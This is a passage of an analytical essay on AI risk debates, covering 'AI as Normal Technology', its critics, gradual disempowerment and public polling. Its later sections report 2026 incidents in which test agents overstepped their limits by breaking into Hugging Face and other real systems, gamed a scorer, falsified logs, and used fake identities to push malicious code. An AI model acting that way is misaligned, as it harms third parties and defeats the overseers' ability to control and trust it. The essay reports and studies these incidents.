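An arms race could weaken those incentives, because a careful company may lose to a reckless one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers also competed at the expense of safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among developers of self-driving cars, Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its unit, while the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. They admit that social media turned out differently, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. Chatbots may resemble social media more than cars, because it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide.

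"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have less reason to race, because a country that deploys unsafe AI mostly hurts itself. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. However, the paper leaves out military AI, where governments have the strongest motive to race.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model usually lacks the context to detect misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is marketing a product or phishing. The paper therefore places the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and, for biological weapons, checks on who buys the materials. This argument works well for phishing but less well for Grok's sexualised images, where the request itself usually made the misuse clear.

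Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of these risks, in the sense that research might show there is no risk. They think it is more like the asteroid YR4 than nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter, whereas no measurement will show that the risk of nuclear war is zero. But research might also show that catastrophic misalignment is a real risk.

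"AI as Normal Technology" questions the risk of losing control on the grounds that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. The PocketOS case fits this argument poorly, because the agent had access to the live database without first proving reliable with less.

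A system that only pretended to behave well could pass such trials. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can detect it by inspecting a model's internals and using other AI. But they don't measure whether detection is keeping pace with deception.

### Resilience or restriction

Policies to restrict who may have powerful AI include licences, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and mostly oppose it. They think enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and training costs keep falling. A single leak of a model's weights could also defeat the policy. And if most applications depended on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect all of them, as computer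 worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

They prefer resilience, and sort the measures for building it into four groups. The first protects democratic foundations, such as a free press. The second builds expertise in government and requires developers to be more open. The third includes early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They think people on every side could support these three groups. The fourth, which includes encouraging competition and open models, would help if AI is an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously, with governments ready to change course.

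Narayanan and Kapoor admit that compromise can't remove the conflict between preparing for superintelligence and treating AI as an ordinary technology. They argue that strong measures against superintelligence carry their own risks, because containing it would mean concentrating control over AI in few hands. If AI is ordinary, the greater danger comes from people and organisations that use it to spy on others, exploit workers or weaken democracy, and concentrated control would help them do so. It could also deprive defenders of tools, since a model that helps an attacker find a software flaw can also help the programmer who would fix it.

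The weak point is timing, because checks on laboratory suppliers stop a terrorist only after a government has introduced them. By the essay's own account, governments have long underinvested in preventing pandemics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes resilience as still "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. (The three had just founded STABL, a nonprofit that will study how institutions can adapt to AI.) Someone could agree that resilience is the better long-term policy and still want restrictions until it is in place.

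*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), another Knight Institute essay, responds to a critic who finds the economic effects of AI so far consistent with a normal technology, but thinks the cyber and biological risks justify "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the drawbacks of such measures and propose ways to build resilience without them.

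In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor correct two impressions left by their original essay. They had presented resilience mainly as a defence against catastrophe, and now say it also matters for diffuse harms that build up across society. They also stress that a normal technology can have unpredictable effects. For example, the psychological harm that some chatbot users suffered surprised most observers, while a widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. People who put present harms first would welcome much of this, although AlgorithmWatch would probably be less willing to wait and adapt.

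### The exchange with "AI 2027"

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of their theses, including that AI diffuses slowly, that "speed limits" constrain AI progress, and that control can suffice without alignment.

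Alexander thinks much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in the essay because they think a better design would not remove the obstacles in the outside world. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, which is a weaker claim than the one in the guide's main text.

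So it matters how close AI is to improving itself. Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions behind two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The original papers' authors then graded the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Nature Portfolio report, reports scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently and caught its own fabrications, but it settled on hypotheses too early and rated its own work too highly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer Anthropic's best.

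A second test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

### What critics say

Some critics think past technologies are a poor guide to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. It also argues that gradual effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. One obvious difference is that earlier machines, such as dynamos, never sought access they had not been given. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they use history only as a default, which specific evidence could overrule. They call their core claim very weak, almost a tautology. But a government can't use a near-tautology to decide which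 risk to put first. It would have to rely on their stronger claims, one of which has already changed. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard, but in September 2026 they wrote that control was not a solved problem.

Other critics object to the word "normal" from the opposite direction. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) treats calling AI normal as a rhetorical move that people can refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

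The dispute over how fast people are adopting AI is partly about what to count. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore insist on distinguishing access from diffusion. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in Lee Vinsel's newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), likewise finds that people are taking up AI in an ordinary, even boring way.

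Their argument from user numbers is weaker. In the guide, they inferred that growth had slowed sharply because ChatGPT took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Soon after they wrote this, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Hours of use would be a better test, but the figures they cite are more than two years old.

The most damaging criticism is that an AI company can put a new model to work internally as soon as it exists, without waiting for customers to change their habits or regulators to approve anything. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports OpenAI's figures for agents used within the company, which finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks of one kind. The July break-in happened during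 a test, before any deployment in the ordinary sense. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, therefore recommends rules for internal deployment.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) largely concede the point in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, writing that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They see the break-in mainly as a security failure that known methods of control would have prevented. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want investment in better controls and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They would still put extra money into control before alignment.

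This answer is a better defense of their advice on control than of the deployment argument. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives society time to adapt to products, but it doesn't protect against a system that does damage before it becomes a product.

### How the predictions stand in December 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. In 2025 they thought automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders, but they now consider it plausible that agents will give attackers the advantage.

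The prediction of gradual economic change has held up better. The Danish and American labour studies found no broad disruption, though their data end in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted slow diffusion in high-stakes work. Their best figure is that about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, but it is too old to show whether diffusion is still slow.

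Proponents of this view expected automation to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of self-improvement. There has been no such moment, but the change at Anthropic has been faster than "gradual" suggests. The estimated share of research there that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Two further predictions were that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* holds that both have failed or soon will. Forecasting is fairly easy to test, because people and models can answer the same questions, but the terms of the comparison are disputed. Alexander argued that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes human tools, among them AI, but the prediction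 can hardly fail if people may use the model they are competing against.

Persuasion is harder to test, since researchers can't ethically persuade people to do things that would seriously harm them. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, the people being persuaded stood to lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity instead. Fraud provides more realistic cases, but complaints filed with the FBI don't show whether the AI was more persuasive than an experienced human scammer would have been.

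Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support their view that danger will grow continuously, with warning signs. Outsiders learned about the rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is encouraging, but any agents that hid their actions well would not be among the known incidents.

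## The case for treating both together

Narayanan and Kapoor thought people on every side could support most of their resilience measures. Other researchers go further and reject the choice between present harms and catastrophe. Some argue that both have the same causes, so tackling those causes would reduce both. Others argue that present harms could build up into a catastrophe even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone. Someone could accept either argument without the other.

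### Shared causes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "risk amplifiers" for conditions that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe, including races between developers, companies that accept known risks for profit, and failures to coordinate. A company that rushes out a product has less time to find out whether it encourages self-harm or can escape a sandbox. Similarly, if nobody can tell why a model produced an output, a rejected job applicant can't challenge it, and a developer can't be sure that the model isn't deceiving its testers.

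These causes don't explain every harm equally well. Opacity and weak accountability contributed to the Dutch benefits scandal, but commercial haste had little to do with it, because the tax authority had no competitors and no product to launch. Voice-cloning fraud mostly depends on criminals using software that works as its makers intended. Haste might therefore account for much of the risk of losing control but only a little of the fraud, in which case a rule that slowed developers down would help more with the former than the latter.

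In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues propose a limit that could address both problems. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents later broke into. Margaret Mitchell was also one of the four researchers who criticised the 2023 pause letter.

Mitchell and her co-authors collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy, and asked how each changed as people gave a system more control. Their scale has five levels:

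| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output |
| Router | Which branch of a program runs |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code |

Up to the fourth level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can block an agent from contacting outsiders, for example. At the fifth level, they can no longer list in advance what the agent might do.

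A more autonomous agent can be more helpful, but the risks to privacy, safety and security rise with each level of autonomy. Errors also spread, because an agent that makes a mistake builds its next step on it. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy and recommend systems that keep some human control. They compare the danger to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

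This argument doesn't depend on AI having aims of its own. Mitchell and her co-authors doubt that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense, so someone who considers rogue AI a fantasy could still support the limit they propose. That limit is also less drastic than Bengio's plan for an AI without goals.

The evidence is fairly weak, because Mitchell and her co-authors reviewed claims and examples and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It is also hard to decide where to set the limit. Many programming agents now write and run code, so a ban on the fifth level could cover many ordinary products. They also give a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous agent runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, safety would depend mostly on the constraints, such as the permissions that were missing at PocketOS. Human control also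 helps only if people check properly, which the detectives who arrested Trevis Williams did not do.

### How smaller harms could add up

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the harms of existing AI could magnify other existential risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a fuller account that distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

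Her main example is a story set in 2040, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda become so common that people no longer know which recordings or news reports to believe.
2. Criminals hijack poorly protected household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids.
3. Governments expand surveillance. People start to censor themselves, and trust in institutions falls.
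4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Automated trading makes markets less stable.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot.
6. Old disinformation now makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail under the unusual conditions.
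7. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The blackout in this story is so destructive because of earlier damage. A society with working institutions and some trust in its government might restore the power and calm the markets, but this one can't. All of this happens without anyone losing control of a superintelligence.

Some of the story's early steps have small counterparts today, such as deepfake fraud and AI-assisted hacking. The later ones are invented, and labour studies so far have found nothing like a 40% loss of jobs. The trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed.

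Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most of the disrupted economies recovered. She acknowledges that researchers still need simulations, and ways to recognise when accumulated damage is approaching a dangerous threshold. She sees no inherent reason to find an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one, which seems fair, though both could be improbable.

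### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control while the economy boomed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a version of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most human work, institutions would no longer need people, and people would find it harder to steer them, since a strike, for example, achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

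Taxes show how this might work. Most governments get much of their money from taxing workers, which gives them a reason to educate those people and keep them reasonably content. If AI systems took over most jobs, tax revenue would come mainly from AI profits, and a government could neglect its citizens without losing much income. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. A government with automated police and soldiers would also have less to fear from a revolt, or from officers who refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would have fewer reasons to respect the results.

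Every AI system in this account could be doing what its owner asked. Aligning each system with its owner would not solve the problem, because companies and countries would still have to adopt AI or fall behind.

The obvious remedy is to share out the money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to live, and recommends ensuring that their needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if most people lived on payments from the state, the state would gain power over them just as they lost their economic power over it. They say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

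The comparison with oil states is less conclusive than it looks. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. So votes seem to matter even when the voters aren't economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues could correctly reply that no government has ever been able to do without workers altogether, but that also means history can't really test their claim.

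Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs or their privacy may strike, protest or vote for restrictions. The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit et al., who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička still sees danger ahead, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives.

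If harms can accumulate in these ways, governments have an extra reason to address those that weaken trust, security or people's bargaining power. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover every present harm. A wrongful arrest may add almost nothing to the chance of a global collapse, though it still violates someone's rights.

### What should count as AI safety?

The division between present and future harms also affects who gets research money and whose advice governments hear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a takeover.

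One argument for treating both together is that the same technical problem often causes both kinds of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. Much AI safety work, such as making models robust to hostile inputs, applies to present systems as well as future ones.

Their other reason is practical. Researchers can run and check experiments on systems that exist. If safety research were defined by catastrophe, two teams could do almost the same experiment, and only the team that connected it to future systems would count as doing it. Companies could also advertise their concern about distant disasters while resisting rules for their current products. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same venues, and AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety"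 teams.

One worry about treating both together is that work on catastrophic risk would lose out. Advocates of the combined approach reply that this work would compete on its merits and would still come first if it prevented more harm, though they suspect that it often wouldn't. This reply doesn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides also disagree about how to judge merit when nobody knows the probability of the worst outcome. Work on present harms is also easier to evaluate, so a committee that wanted measurable results might favour it even if work on catastrophic risk mattered more. A separate budget for catastrophic risk would guard against that bias, but it would keep some of the division that the advocates want to remove.

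### Does one concern distract from the other?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues break this claim into parts. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer attention towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

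They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, as executives have been in other industries, but tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. As for the politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which concerned catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

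These examples refute the claim that warnings of extinction stopped governments from acting on present harms, but they don't prove that nothing was lost. SB 1047 took up lawmakers' time even though it never became law, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with that time. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction may occur in practice.

#### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times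 so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

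| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
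| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second experiment did, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

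This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But participants read only five headlines, which may have less effect than years of news coverage. They could also rate both kinds of harm highly without giving anything up, whereas legislators have limited time. In a University of Zurich statement about the study, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

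*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

There is little evidence on those questions. Swoboda and colleagues report that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew, which is evidence against a large diversion of money. AI safety research attracted a rich funder in Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. A better test would compare how legislative staff and regulators spent their time before and after 2023, ideally in several countries.

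### What the public fears

American polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that many people worry about both. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm. Another poll, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. That poll appeared shortly after warnings from industry insiders, so some of the concern may fade.

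Other polls asked about less extreme effects. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism. These fears are closer to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to a takeover. In the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents were concerned about jobs but optimistic about scientific advances, and wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

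Opinion also differs by party. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The question does not distinguish between kinds of risk.

These figures don't show how a government should divide its budget, since few of the questions made people choose between the two problems, but they suggest that a politician who took both seriously would have public support. Campaigners might also do better by starting with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the events of 2026, which may have made the warnings more persuasive.

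### Finite budgets

Even if the public supports action on both, governments can't fund everything, and some measures help with only one problem. Removing biased and toxic text from training data may reduce discrimination, but Swoboda and colleagues note that it might do nothing about existential risk. Kasirzadeh's own proposals would require two sets of institutions: central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators who watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors. Some measures also reduce one problem but make the other worse.

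Supporters of a joint approach can reply that governments fund particular measures, not categories of risk. Liability for harm, limits on what AI agents can access, and legal powers to demand a company's records would help with both problems, so a government could start with those. The total budget may also grow if people with different fears support the same law.

This is a good reason not to begin by ranking the two problems. But once a government has adopted the measures that serve both, it still has to decide whether its next ten inspectors should audit hiring software or test whether a frontier model can escape its sandbox. Money may not be the main constraint, because few people can do that testing, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

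## Whether today's systems act beyond their instructions

The number of inspectors a government should assign to frontier models depends partly on what those models already do without permission. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. For example, models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a safety test might miss behaviour that appears later.

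Much of the evidence at that point came from experiments. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) collected results for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In various tests, models had deceived their operators, copied their own weights to other servers, and got around shutdown mechanisms. It can be hard to tell whether such results show a dangerous tendency or role-play, because researchers often build situations that encourage misbehaviour, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may simply continue the story.

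In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during their tests. None of the tests was meant to check whether the agents would misbehave, but all of them measured hacking skill, so the agents were already trying to break into something.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

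*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which should have had no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

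Their motive was odd. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scoring program to check their records and disqualify any agent that had used the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on that check, and the agents could simply have handed in their flags. (Words such as "expected" describe what the agents wrote and did, and imply nothing about feelings.)

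OpenAI's report instead says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. The outside account of their motive seems more convincing, because the agents could already produce every flag and had little need for the solutions.

The agents also organised themselves, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. "Recruiters" pressed agents with little working time left to volunteer. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

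At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and shut down the research model over the following days. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

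Some agents also tampered with the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contain falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small trials. The agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no case in which they reasoned about fooling people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if they concern different logs.

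#### Earlier signs

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In May, agents in training were given tasks that depended on files they could not reach, and they began leaving requests for one another. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a shared server, and OpenAI disconnected it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the message board that led to the attack appeared the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the significance of the agents' communication.

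OpenAI also traces the agents' behaviour back to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program from its outputs. The agent got hold of the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy as a correct answer. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that this kind of cheating had increased as training went on, as had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. Agents did not communicate with each other much more often, but their communication became more serious. For example, agents shared data they should not have.

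#### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions. Those questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. The investigators say they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their conclusions.

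A larger problem is that the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't notice it lying but can't rule that out. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since the investigators traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

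### Anthropic's search of its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside supplier. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

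What the models then did varied a good deal:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
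- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model generates before it acts. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation for the Mythos 5 case, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote about them.

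The change of mind came from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly but tended not to when the correct answer would have ended its task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", and calls the willingness to risk harm to complete a task "recklessness".

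These experiments are more informative than most because they start from a real event and include a comparison, which a single transcript can't provide. When Anthropic restarted the research model from points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic also tested different models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better on real systems. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing on the real internet, so a model's statement that its environment is simulated is poor evidence that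 it would stop if the environment were real.

### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after release. In late July it was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

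In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used these identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

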